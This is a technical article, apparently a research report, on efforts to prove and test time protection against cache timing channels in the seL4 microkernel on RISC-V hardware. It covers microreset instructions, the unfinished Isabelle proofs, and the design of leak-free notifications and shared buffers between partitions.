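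The committee also proposed a separate group for speculation barriers, instructions that stop a processor from executing code before it knows whether that code should run. A barrier can't replace a reset because, like the existing protections against Spectre, it still allows signalling through ordinary memory accesses.

By February 2025, the task group was discussing a draft extension called Zifencetime, according to RISC-V International's *2025-02-11 Ordinary Meeting Notes* (2025). RISC-V International's *RISC-V Tech Journal* includes a January 2026 call for a new chair and vice-chair, but its entries from October 2025 to March 2026 mention no vote on the extension.

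A proof about the hardware is also still to come. The Munich company PlanV leads PISTIs-V, a project to build a verified system from seL4 and RISC-V hardware. The project includes verifying CVA6's implementation of fence.t, according to *Vertrauenswürdige Technische Wertschöpfungsketten*, a summary by its German funding agency, Cyberagentur. The publications listed on Trustworthy Systems' *PISTIs-V* page, the latest from July 2026, don't yet include such a proof.

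### From open cores to commercial chips

No commercial processor is known to offer an equivalent of microreset. Commercial RISC-V chips also lack narrower protections. *Spectre on RISC-V Silicon* (2026) found that all the out-of-order RISC-V processors on the market (SiFive's P550 and T-Head's C910 and C920) were vulnerable to Spectre attacks. Attacks in the study read arbitrary kernel memory on real hardware.

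An instruction that clears a cache can also help an attacker if ordinary programs can use it. On the C910, they can flush cache lines, so an attacker can flush a line and later time an access to it to see whether the victim has loaded it again. *Systematic Assessment of Cache Timing Vulnerabilities on RISC-V Processors* (2025) finds that this makes attacks possible that SiFive's cores don't allow, and recommends restricting the instruction to the processor's most privileged mode.

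The CVA6 experiments show that a nearly complete reset is feasible with little overhead on at least one simple core, which weakens the objection that the overhead would be too high for manufacturers to accept. The exact figures may not hold on faster chips. The prototype ran at 50 MHz on a reprogrammable chip, and the percentages assume that a 1 GHz version would need the same number of cycles, although main memory tends to take more cycles on a faster core. Fence.t clears only the core, so it wouldn't have removed the leak that Sethu traced to the display controller.

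The experiments are even weaker evidence of whether a particular commercial chip is safe. Wistoff and colleagues could read CVA6's full design and simulate it cycle by cycle, and they still needed several attempts to find what was leaking. Someone testing a closed chip can only measure timings, and couldn't run AutoCC without the manufacturer's source code. If a manufacturer added a reset instruction to such a chip, customers would have to trust its claim that the reset was complete, or rely on an inspector with access to the design.

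## The unfinished proof of time protection

Tests of time protection cover only the senders and receivers that testers think to build, whereas a proof would have to cover every program a partition might run. In 2011 the seL4 team considered such a proof infeasible for timing channels. Manufacturers don't publish exactly how a processor's hidden state affects its speed, and the same instruction can take orders of magnitude longer in one state than another.

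In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray argued that a proof doesn't need exact execution times. If two partitions, P1 and P2, may not communicate at all, we can show that P2 can't affect P1's speed by identifying the hidden state that P1's speed depends on and proving that P2 can't influence it. This turns the question about timing into one about stored state, which the methods of the confidentiality proof can handle.

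### Time as a function of hidden state

Heiser, Klein and Murray proposed adding a clock and a rough picture of the hidden state to the formal model. Each step moves the clock forward:

new time = old time + d(h).

Here h is the hidden state that the step depends on, and d is the function that gives the step's duration for each h. The proof doesn't require a definition of d, because it uses only the fact that the step takes equally long in any two runs where h is the same.

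The kernel's countermeasures then become ordinary program properties. Correct colouring is an invariant about which memory belongs to which partition. Correct flushing means that the kernel flushes at every switch, and checking the padding means comparing two clock readings.

Their sketch of the proof considers what P1 might do next:

- P1 runs an ordinary instruction. It can reach only P1's own memory, since any other access would cause a fault. The duration therefore depends on parts of the cache that P2 can't affect, or that the kernel has reset since P2 ran.
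- P1 makes a system call. The kernel runs P1's own copy of the kernel code and uses P1's data. It may also use the few pieces of data that all partitions share, so the proof must show that P2 can't affect how long those accesses take.
- P1's turn ends. The padding makes the switch finish at a fixed time.

The argument assumes that the hardware provides ways to divide or reset hidden state, that these work, and that they cover all the hidden state that affects speed. The Haswell processor that Ge and colleagues tested apparently does not meet these assumptions, because no available reset clears its prefetcher's record of past accesses. The sketch also takes the padding length from a separate worst-case analysis.

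### The unknown order of memory accesses

This argument proved harder to formalize than the sketch suggests. A cache's contents depend on the order in which a program accesses data, as well as on which data it accesses. Suppose three pieces of data, A, B and C, compete for a cache set with room for two, and the cache discards whatever has gone unused longest. Reading them in the order A, B, C leaves B and C in the cache, while the order C, B, A leaves B and A.

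Nobody can determine the actual order of memory accesses from the kernel's source code, because the compiler may rearrange them, and so may a processor that executes instructions out of order. The cache's rule for discarding data is also often secret. Buckley, Sison and colleagues call this the unknown-trace problem in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*. A trace is a sequence of reads, writes, flushes and waits.

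The 2013 confidentiality proof fixed every visible choice in the specification. That doesn't work here because the instruction set deliberately leaves such details to the manufacturer. Buckley and colleagues add that even a complete description of a processor would be far too complex to reason about formally. But the team couldn't leave the order unspecified, since a processor whose order depended on P2's secret would then satisfy the specification.

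### What a partition can observe

Solving this problem first required a definition of freedom from timing channels. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) provided one. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) summarises the property informally as the requirement that one partition's activity must not change what another can observe, where the observable state now includes hidden state and the exact time.

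The definition divides hidden state into two kinds. Flushable state is everything that the kernel resets at a switch, such as the L1 caches, the TLB and the branch predictor. Partitionable state is everything that the kernel divides in space, mainly the larger caches. In the version that Buckley and colleagues use, what a partition can observe depends on whether it is running:

| | While the partition runs | While it waits |
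|---|---|---|
| Flushable state | all of it | none |
| The partition's own part of the larger caches | yes | yes, except where shared kernel data may go |
| Places in the larger caches where shared kernel data may go | yes | no |
| Exact time | yes | no |

The definition counts a waiting partition's own part of the cache as observable, even though the partition can't observe anything while it waits, because it will find that part unchanged when it next runs. Flushable state may hold another partition's secrets in the meantime, as long as the kernel clears it before the waiting partition runs again.

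### Touched addresses

Buckley and colleagues replaced the unknown trace with the touched addresses, a set that contains every address the kernel might access while serving a partition. The set may also include addresses the kernel doesn't access. For example, it can contain a thread's whole record when the kernel reads only one field, or everything a table refers to when the kernel reads only one entry. The extra addresses do no harm as long as they all belong to the running partition.

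The set concerns the kernel because page tables already restrict user programs to their own coloured pages. As Liang points out, no hardware mechanism would stop the kernel from touching another partition's memory, and checking every access in software would add too much overhead. Someone therefore has to prove that the kernel never touches that memory.

This coarse description is enough because the countermeasures are coarse too. The kernel resets everything inside the core, so the proof doesn't have to track how a program used the core. For the larger caches, the proof has to track only which partition's share the kernel used.

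What remains is to get from a set of addresses to a trace. Let T be the touched addresses and v the hidden state that the running partition can observe, including the time. The model contains an unspecified function, the trace selector, that produces the trace for each step:

trace = select(T, v).

If T is {1, 2}, for example, the result might be "read 1, write 2", "write 2, read 1", or a much longer sequence that includes flushes. The proof assumes nothing about the function except that the trace stays within T, so it holds for every such function, including one that describes what the actual processor does.

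The selector may not use any hidden state outside v. Without this restriction, it could pick "read 1, read 2" during P1's turn if P2's secret bit is 0, and "read 2, read 1" if it is 1. Both traces stay within P1's memory, but they could leave P1's part of the cache in different states, and P1 could measure the difference. With the restriction, the same T and v always give the same trace, so the order, though unknown, can't reveal P2's secret.

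In hardware terms, the restriction means that memory accesses during P1's turn can't depend on what is in P2's part of the cache. This assumption about the processor needs checking. A prefetcher attached to a shared cache could violate it by using a record of P2's accesses to decide what to load for P1.

### The subset invariant

The main condition on the kernel is the partition subset invariant. Let phys(a) be the physical location of address a according to the page table, and let memory(P) be the physical memory of the running partition P. The invariant is then

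{ phys(a) : a ∈ T } ⊆ memory(P).

The condition concerns physical locations because they determine where the larger caches store data. Buckley and colleagues treat shared kernel data as an exception with its own rules.

The invariant helps when comparing two runs in which P1 is running and P2 holds different secrets. From P1's point of view, T and v are the same in both runs, so the trace is the same and changes P1's observable hidden state in the same way. P2 is waiting, and its part of the cache doesn't change because every access falls in P1's part. The confidentiality proof splits into the same two cases.

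T must also be the same in both runs. If the kernel touched one set of P1's objects when P2's secret was 0 and a different set when it was 1, the cache would reveal the secret even if all of those objects lay in P1's memory. Buckley and colleagues therefore add this requirement to confidentiality-u, the condition on single steps from the 2013 proof.

### Following a secret through one switch

Suppose that a program in P2 holds a secret bit and that P1 runs next. During its turn, P2 can vary its memory accesses and system calls according to the bit. The model assumes the worst, that the secret ends up everywhere P2 could have put it:

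| Where the secret may be | How it gets there | What keeps P1 from learning it |
|---|---|---|
| State inside the core | P2's instructions and memory accesses | the kernel resets all of this state |
| P2's part of the larger caches | P2's accesses, and the kernel's on its behalf | P1 can't observe this part, so the secret can stay |
| Places in the larger caches where shared kernel data may go | the kernel's accesses, and P2's own data that competes for the same space | the kernel flushes these places |
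| The clock | a system call that runs past the end of the turn, or a slow flush | the kernel waits until a fixed time |

The model splits the switch into three parts. The kernel first finishes its work for P2, when it may touch only P2's memory. It then carries out the countermeasures, when it may only reset the core, flush selected parts of the larger caches and wait. Finally, it works for P1 and may touch only P1's memory.

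The wait has to come after the flushes, because how long they take can depend on the secret. The wait prevents the secret from affecting the timing only if the fixed time is late enough for the slowest case.

The model also allows an optional part in which the kernel accesses both partitions' memory. The trace of this part may depend only on information already available to both partitions. Ge and colleagues' kernel would have needed this part because it copied the kernel stack from one partition to the next. Buckley and colleagues removed the copy after finding that it was unnecessary, since the stack's contents are always the same at that point.

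### A theorem with conditions

Buckley and colleagues proved the following in Isabelle. Suppose that a system satisfies their version of confidentiality-u, and that it consists only of

- operations that obey the partition subset invariant, and
- correctly implemented partition switches.

Then the system together with its hidden state and clock also satisfies confidentiality-u, meaning that no step leaks one partition's secrets into hidden state that another partition can observe.

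The theorem is proved for any kernel that meets its conditions, but nobody has yet proved that seL4 meets them, so it doesn't yet establish anything about seL4's timing. It is still real progress, because before 2023 it wasn't clear what one would have to prove about seL4.

In seL4's existing model, programs can't observe time or hidden state, so the model can't represent a program in P1 that times its memory accesses and acts on the result. Adding this would have affected all the existing proofs, which come to well over a million lines. Buckley and colleagues instead put hidden state in a separate model that follows the existing one, and argue that this is enough. A program can learn only what is in the hidden state it can observe, so it can't learn any secrets if that state contains none while it runs. This argument for why the formal property is the right one seems sound, but it is made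 in English and is not part of the theorem.

Earlier proofs covered simpler defences. In 2012, Barthe and colleagues proved, for an idealised model of virtual machines, that flushing the whole cache at every switch prevents leaks through it, though this defence is much slower. As far as Buckley and colleagues know, only their proof and the definition it builds on handle both state that a kernel divides and state that it resets.

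#### What seL4 still has to satisfy

- The kernel must obey the subset invariant in every system call and interrupt, and the touched addresses must not depend on another partition's secrets.
- Each switch must contain the right operations in the right order. The abstract specification has no hidden state, so a specification of a kernel that never flushed anything could look just the same. The person applying the theorem has to identify the steps that make up a switch.
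- The schedule must leave room for the padding.
- All of this must carry over from the specification to the C code, and eventually to the binary. Buckley and colleagues expected that it would but had not proved it.

They also limited the theorem's use on seL4 to a single core without hyperthreading and to partitions that have no permitted communication.

#### What the hardware has to satisfy

- One operation must reset all hidden state inside the core, and its duration may depend only on that state.
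- Colouring must really divide the larger caches. The time to access an address may depend only on which other addresses are cached among those that compete for the same space.
- If the kernel flushes single addresses from a larger cache, the duration may depend only on cached addresses of the same colour.
- The kernel must be able to wait until a fixed time after the timer interrupt.
- Flushes must have a known worst-case duration, and so must any system call or interrupt that begins just before a turn ends.

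Some of these conditions were not in the team's earlier definition. The researchers added them while trying to write the proof, which required them to state what the duration of each operation may depend on. The fence.t instruction on the CVA6 core is meant to provide the reset and the wait, but the theorem assumes that the instruction works correctly.

#### A countermeasure that couldn't be proved

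In the proof work, Buckley and colleagues also found that prefetching, Ge and colleagues' technique of reading all the shared kernel data into the cache at every switch, doesn't put the cache into a predictable state. No sequence of ordinary reads and writes is certain to do so unless one knows the exact rule the cache uses to choose what to discard. Sison argues that asking manufacturers to reveal that rule would be intrusive, and that asking them for a flush instruction is more reasonable.

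In 2023, the team thought it could avoid the problem. With the partition scheduler, the kernel could give each partition its own copy of practically all the shared data. Only a link to the next partition in the schedule would still be shared, and the kernel always reads it the same way. But in 2026, Sison still listed flushing parts of the larger caches as crucial for handling shared kernel data. Sethu's tests had meanwhile found a tiny leak that appeared to come from the scheduler's queues, so removing the shared data completely may be harder than it looked.

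### Testing the revised kernel

The researchers changed the experimental kernel to make it easier to verify. In Ge and colleagues' version, the initial thread could clone kernels during system startup. The new version creates the copies at boot from a fixed configuration, which requires fewer changes to the system calls that the proofs describe. It also flushes earlier in the switch. A check of the code showed that everything the kernel touches after that point belongs to the next partition, so the flush did not have to wait until just before the return to the program.

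To check that separate kernels still worked after these changes, Buckley and colleagues repeated an attack through the kernel's code in the last-level cache. The sender either did nothing, to send a 0, or made a particular system call, to send a 1. The receiver then made the same call and measured how long it took.

With 100,000 samples, they measured these leaks in thousandths of a bit:

| | Leak (M) | Limit of what chance could explain (M0) |
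|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Separate kernels | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The leak through the shared kernel was small but nearly a hundred times the threshold. With separate kernels, the measured leak was no greater than chance could explain. The low threshold makes this test more sensitive than many earlier ones, but it covers only one system call and one way of sending information. The result agrees with the theorem's prediction but doesn't show that the kernel meets the theorem's conditions.

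### Why the first plan stalled

The team planned to use the abstract specification to track the set of touched addresses, T. Before the kernel fetched an object, the specification would add the object's addresses to T. Any access to an address outside T would count as a failure. The refinement proofs already have to show that the specification never fails, so the completed proofs would also show that T contained every address accessed. T would exist only in the proof and take no memory or time in the running kernel.

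With tracking, reading memory changed the state. This was a problem because many existing proofs depend on certain functions leaving the state unchanged. They express this as a Hoare triple, {P} f {P}, which holds for every property P if whatever was true before f runs is still true afterwards. Suppose that f looks up a thread's priority, and let P be "T is empty". With tracking, P can be true before the lookup and false after it. The triple then fails, and so does every proof that used it, although f still changes nothing in the actual kernel.

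The researchers could repair such a proof by showing that f changes nothing except T, and that the property in question doesn't mention T. They built tools to automate some of this, but there were too many cases. In *Updating L4v Invariants to Aid Time Protection Proofs*, Nair (2025) reports that the team had to update about 125 functions in the specification, which broke well over 900 lemmas. Nair estimates the whole repair at one to two years of work. At least nine months of it remained when the project went on hold.

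At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, Sison said that more than 685 breakages remained in the proofs of the kernel's invariants, integrity and confidentiality. The refinement proofs would have added more, but the team didn't know how many.

Even a complete repair would have left a problem with refinement. The plan required each more detailed version of the kernel to touch only addresses that the version above it had predicted:

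T(C code) ⊆ T(intermediate specification) ⊆ T(abstract specification).

But the C code also uses memory that the abstract specification doesn't describe, such as the kernel's global variables, which have no addresses at the abstract level. The set therefore tends to grow at each level, but the plan works only if it stays the same or shrinks.

### A fixed set instead of a record

The Australian Research Council helped fund the work up to 2023. After a pause, Nair and Liang took up the problem again in their 2025 undergraduate theses at the University of New South Wales. Cyberagentur, the German agency behind the PISTIs-V project, and the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit, now fund the work.

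The new approach came out of discussions with the people who maintain seL4's proofs. The proof now checks that each address the kernel accesses is in the running partition's memory, instead of recording the addresses. The set of addresses in that memory stays the same throughout the partition's turn, so a read no longer changes anything and the old proofs keep working. If every access passes the check, this set can replace T, and the subset invariant holds automatically. The set should also be the same in any two runs with the same partition running, so the extra requirement on T would be easy to meet.

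Proofcraft's planned work on multicore seL4 also needs to account for the kernel's memory accesses, and doing so in the abstract specification would interfere with tools it has already built. Nair reports that Proofcraft therefore intends to do it at the level of the C code, where the time protection proof could also use the result. As of November 2025, that work had not begun.

#### References that stay inside a partition

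The checks at the C level succeed only if the kernel never follows a reference out of the running partition's memory. Nair worked on an invariant of the abstract specification meant to ensure this: every kernel object in a partition's memory refers only to addresses in that memory. If the invariant holds, the kernel cannot start from a thread in P1 and reach P2 by following references.

The invariant doesn't hold while the system is starting, because the initial thread needs access to everything to divide it up. The proof therefore assumes that the invariant holds at the end of set-up, just as the confidentiality proof assumes a correct arrangement of capabilities. It then has to show that every kernel operation preserves the invariant. Nair proved this for a sample of the specification's functions and left the rest for later work.

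The C code may make the invariant harder to use, because its linked list of capabilities lets an operation in one partition update a pointer stored next to another partition's capability. The integrity proof could ignore such updates, but they still affect the cache, so a proof about timing would have to rule them out or deal with them separately.

#### Checks in the model of the C code

When Isabelle imports the kernel's C code, it gives every use of a pointer a guard, a condition that must be proved true. The existing guards require, for example, that the pointer isn't null. Liang added the condition that the address lies in the running partition's memory. The guards exist only in the model, so they don't slow the kernel down.

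Liang added matching checks to the intermediate specification. They require each access to a kernel object to stay in the running partition. The refinement proof may assume that these checks succeed, because proving that is a separate task for the level above. If the C code accesses the same objects in the same order, its guards must also succeed.

The demonstration covers a small part of the kernel:

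- For a function that reads a capability from its slot, the proof is complete.
- For one that looks up a capability by its address, the proof assumes a result about the most difficult part, the search through the capability tables.
- For one that updates a capability, Liang finished one of two required proofs and nearly finished the other.

Liang spent about 10 person-weeks on preparation, 5 on the first of these functions and only 1 on updating a capability. This suggests that further functions could go quickly, and Liang is cautiously optimistic that the method will work for the whole kernel. But Liang spent much of the early time learning the tools, and the functions are among the simplest, with no loops. Liang deliberately avoided operations such as retyping memory and passing messages. The demonstration also assumes a map of which partition owns each address, which another project would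 have to derive from the system's capabilities.

The team could carry out seL4's earlier security proofs on the abstract specification alone. The new approach loses that advantage because its checks are in the C code. The researchers have to prove time protection there directly, with help from invariants proved at more abstract levels, but they no longer have to predict at the abstract level which addresses the C code will use.

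### The position in September 2026

Sison reported progress at both levels. The proof that references stay inside a partition, which continues Nair's work, was under way across the abstract specification. The group had connected the specification to the 2023 theorem except for that invariant. Work to carry the result down to the C code, building on Liang's, also continued. Three months earlier, in the talk *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, Sison (2026) had named two difficulties at the C level: the code accesses additional addresses, and the checks have to scale to the whole kernel.

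All of this concerns seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V with partitions that may not communicate. Liang's thesis does not cover the seL4 project's usual next step, extending the proof from the C code to the binary. A proof that holds for every possible order of memory accesses should still hold if the compiler reorders them. But the compiler can also add accesses, for example to save a register on the stack, and someone would still have to show that these stay within the running partition's memory.

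## One-way communication without a return channel

A proof about partitions that are forbidden to communicate would cover few practical systems. An encryption program, for example, has to receive the data it encrypts and pass on the result. Threads on seL4 usually exchange large amounts of data through shared memory and use notifications to coordinate access to it. Sethu pointed out that neither is safe across partitions in the experimental kernel with time protection, and designed versions of both that should carry information in one direction only.

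The two-partition example has both kinds of link from P1 to P2. Suppose P1 collects public data and P2 combines it with secrets. The confidentiality theorem rules out any flow of information from P2 to P1 through stored state. But if P1 has a clock, P2 can send information to P1 through either link.

### How a reader can signal to a writer

P2 can't change a single byte of the shared memory. It can still change which parts of that memory are in the cache, as Sison explained at the 2026 seL4 Summit:

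1. P1 writes to the shared memory, which brings some of it into the larger cache outside the core.
2. P2 runs. To send a 1, it reads other parts of the shared memory that compete for the same cache sets, and so pushes out what P1 had there. To send a 0, it reads nothing.
3. P1 times its next access. A slow access means 1.

Cache colouring doesn't prevent this, because a page has the same colour whichever partition uses it. Resetting the core doesn't help either, since the signal is in a cache outside the core. The kernel can't supervise the reads, because programs read memory without calling the kernel.

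### How a receiver can signal to a sender

An ordinary notification takes longer to send if a thread of P2 is waiting for it, because the kernel has to wake the thread instead of just recording the signal. In Sethu's test, this delay leaked 1 bit per signal to P1, so it always revealed whether P2 was waiting. P2 can also slow the send by pushing the notification's record out of the cache, which leaked 0.23 bits to P1.

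*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* explains why padding every signal to the same duration isn't enough. Waking a thread uses different addresses from recording a signal, so the two leave different traces in the L1 caches. Because P1 is still running, the kernel hasn't yet reset the core, and P1 can find those traces with prime-and-probe.

Sethu therefore built a separate kind of notification:

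- During P1's turn, the kernel only records the signal. It runs the same instructions and touches the same addresses whatever P2 is doing.
- The kernel wakes P2's thread at the start of P2's next turn. The core is reset again before P1 next runs, which removes the traces.
- The notification's record has one of P2's colours, so P1 can't affect it except by sending a signal.
- The kernel pads the recording step to 250 cycles, because the record may or may not be in the cache.
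- All the signals that P1 sends in one turn wake at most one thread. Otherwise P1 could create so much work that P2's turn overran, and a third partition would notice the delay.

Postponing the wake-up costs P2 little, since its threads couldn't have run before its next turn anyway.

The padding leaked information at first because the kernel waited in a loop that took several cycles per pass and could overshoot the target slightly. With 5 cycles per pass and a target of 700, an operation that takes 205 cycles ends at exactly 700, but one that takes 203 ends at 703. P1 could still obtain 0.085 bits from such differences. Sethu fixed this by adding a row of instructions that do nothing. After the loop, the kernel jumps to a point in the row that leaves just enough instructions to make up the difference.

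The table shows how much P1 could learn about P2, in thousandths of a bit, with M0 in brackets. For each L1 cache, it gives the result of the test in which ordinary notifications leaked more.

| What P1 measures | Ordinary notification | New notification |
|---|---|---|
| Time to signal, depending on whether P2 is waiting | 1,000 (0.2) | 0.1 (0.2) |
| Time to signal, depending on P2's cache use | 231.7 (0.2) | 0.9 (1.1) |
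| Traces in the L1 instruction cache | 584.9 (1.0) | 0.6 (1.1) |
| Traces in the L1 data cache | 991.0 (0.2) | 0.3 (0.7) |

The low thresholds make this fairly strong evidence. The padding is less certain because the 250 cycles come from measurement, in which the slowest of 10,000 trials took 230. A signal takes 1,347 cycles instead of 1,211 when the data is in the cache, and waking a thread adds about 2,800 cycles to the partition switch.

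### Why prefetching fails

One option for shared memory is prefetching, in which the kernel reads the whole buffer at every switch. Ge and colleagues used it for the kernel's own shared data until the 2023 proof work found that it is unreliable unless the cache's eviction rule is known.

That argument included no measurements and covered only data that competes with other programs' data for cache space, so prefetching might still have worked for a buffer with its own cache colour. Sethu tested both cases on Cheshire, a RISC-V system built around the CVA6 core. Cheshire's last-level cache has 8 lines per set and evicts a random line when a set is full.

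In the first test, a two-page buffer had the same colour as the malicious program's private memory. Two lines of the buffer, A and B, compete for each set:

- If the malicious program leaves the set empty, the kernel reads A and B, and both stay in the cache.
- If the program fills the set with its own data, reading A evicts one of the eight lines and reading B evicts another. There is a 1 in 8 chance that B evicts A.

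The buffer covers 64 such sets, so on average about 8 lines are missing if the program has filled them all, and none if it has done nothing. An observer who timed reads of the whole buffer could clearly see the difference.

Sethu then gave the buffer its own colour and made it nine pages long, so that nine lines competed for eight places. The observer timed one page, and the malicious program either read the other eight or left them alone. There seemed to be no leak over thousands of rounds, but a weak one appeared when Sethu emptied the cache before each round.

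In the thesis, Sethu attributes it to "eviction chains". Let A be the observer's line in some set, and P0 to P7 the lines that the malicious program can read. At the switch, the kernel reads A, then P0 to P7 in order.

If the program has read nothing, A and P0 to P6 fill the set. Reading P7 then evicts one of them, with a 12.5% chance that it is A.

If the program has already read P0 to P7, the set is full from the start. Reading A evicts one of them, say P1. The kernel then has to load P1 again, which might evict P3, and loading P3 again might evict A. Any reload can evict A, and adding up all the possible chains gives a probability of about 20% that this happens, so the observer finds A missing more often.

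Prefetching the buffer once before either program starts still left a leak of 42 thousandths of a bit, against an M0 of 8. Adding five unused pages in the middle of the buffer made the chains longer and raised the leak to 118 thousandths, with an M0 of 2.3. The leak shrank towards zero over about ten uses, because repeated prefetching weakens the malicious program's influence.

A leak that fades so quickly probably couldn't transmit a long key. But the policy still forbids it, and a slightly different buffer nearly tripled it, so another design might leak more. Sison notes that the leak occurs when the buffer has more lines than fit in a set, which suggests that a small enough buffer would be safe on this cache. Proving that would again require knowing the eviction rule. Cheshire's cache also has only four colours, so reserving one for a buffer takes a quarter of the cache away from ordinary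 use.

### Copying instead of sharing

Each partition can instead have its own copy of the buffer, in its own colour. After P1's turn, the kernel copies P1's version into P2's. P2's reads then affect only P2's part of the cache. The copying time depends on what is in the cache, so the kernel has to pad that time.

A program can also do the copying, with no kernel changes beyond the new notifications. In Sethu's design, P2's highest-priority thread copies the buffer at the start of each turn. P2's other threads can then run while it waits for a notification from a helper thread in P1.

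This handshake also needs a notification from P2 to P1. The notification carries no information if the copying thread always sends it at the same point. But the existing confidentiality rules would treat it as permission for information to flow from P2 to P1, so someone would have to trust or verify that thread.

Sethu tested both versions with malicious readers and malicious writers and found no leak above M0. These tests were less sensitive than those for notifications, with thresholds of 12 to 44 thousandths of a bit. Some also relied on prefetching the scheduler's data to suppress the unexplained leak there.

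The table gives the time for a partition switch in cycles, with the increase over a switch without copying in brackets:

| Buffer size | Copied by the kernel | Copied by a program |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer | 161,965 | 161,965 |
| 1 page | 216,937 (34%) | 203,423 (26%) |
| 2 pages | 272,007 (68%) | 233,835 (44%) |
| 20 pages | 1,263,082 (680%) | 781,821 (383%) |

Each page adds 19–34% to the switch time, mostly because the padding has to allow for the slowest copy. Sethu couldn't explain why the kernel's worst case was so much slower than the program's.

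The slowdown of the whole system depends on how often it switches. On this 50 MHz prototype, the kernel takes an extra 1.1 milliseconds to copy one page, which is just under 3% of a 40-millisecond turn. Copying twenty pages takes 22 milliseconds, more than half the turn. Copying is therefore practical for short messages but not for something like video. A large copy can also slow the reader by pushing its other data out of the cache, which these figures don't include.

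### A cache with partitions that the kernel can flush

A true shared buffer needs hardware that can clear the buffer's part of the cache. Some processors can flush individual addresses from their larger caches, but Cheshire has no instruction for this. It has a newer feature, a last-level cache that can be partitioned dynamically. Software controls how many cache sets each partition gets and which memory addresses use it, and can flush one partition without affecting the others.

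The kernel could give a shared buffer its own part of the cache and flush that part at every switch. Neither partition would then find any trace of the other's reads. The flush would still need padding, but a small part should take less time to flush, and the kernel wouldn't have to copy anything.

This feature can't be used with cache colouring because both divide the cache by sets, so the developers have to rework how time protection divides the cache on Cheshire. Sison reported in September 2026 that Julia Vassiliki, a developer in the group, was doing this work and that the team was adding the padding. There are no published measurements yet of whether it closes the channel or how much time it saves.

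Arm's MPAM extension offers a comparable option, which can restrict a program's memory requests to certain ways of a cache. Ways divide a cache differently from colours, so a kernel could use both. Sethu suggests confining a shared buffer to a single way, but whether this is possible depends on what the chip's manufacturer has implemented.

### Rules finer than "P1 may send to P2"

Under the existing confidentiality policy, if P1 may send information to P2, the theorem places no limit on what P2 learns about P1. If hidden state such as the caches were added to the model without changing this rule, the policy would let P2 learn from the traces that P1's other work leaves in the caches, even if P1 intended to share only one page. The theorem could then hold for a kernel that never reset the core when switching from P1 to P2.

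A useful policy would have to distinguish between parts of a partition. It might allow this much:

| Part of P1 | May P2 learn about it? |
|---|---|
| Contents of the shared buffer | yes |
| P1's private memory | no |
| Traces of P1's activity inside the core | no |
| P1's part of the larger caches | no |

The definition of time protection that Sison, Buckley and colleagues published in 2023 can express such rules, including ones that allow a flow only at certain times, but nobody has yet proved that seL4 enforces one.

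The new notifications would also break the 2023 theorem's condition that the kernel touch only P1's memory while P1 runs, because sending a signal writes to a record in P2's memory. Copying by the kernel may be easier to verify, since it touches both partitions' memory only during the switch, and the theorem already allows an optional part of the switch to do that. Buckley and colleagues expected notifications between partitions to need a more sophisticated version of that part.
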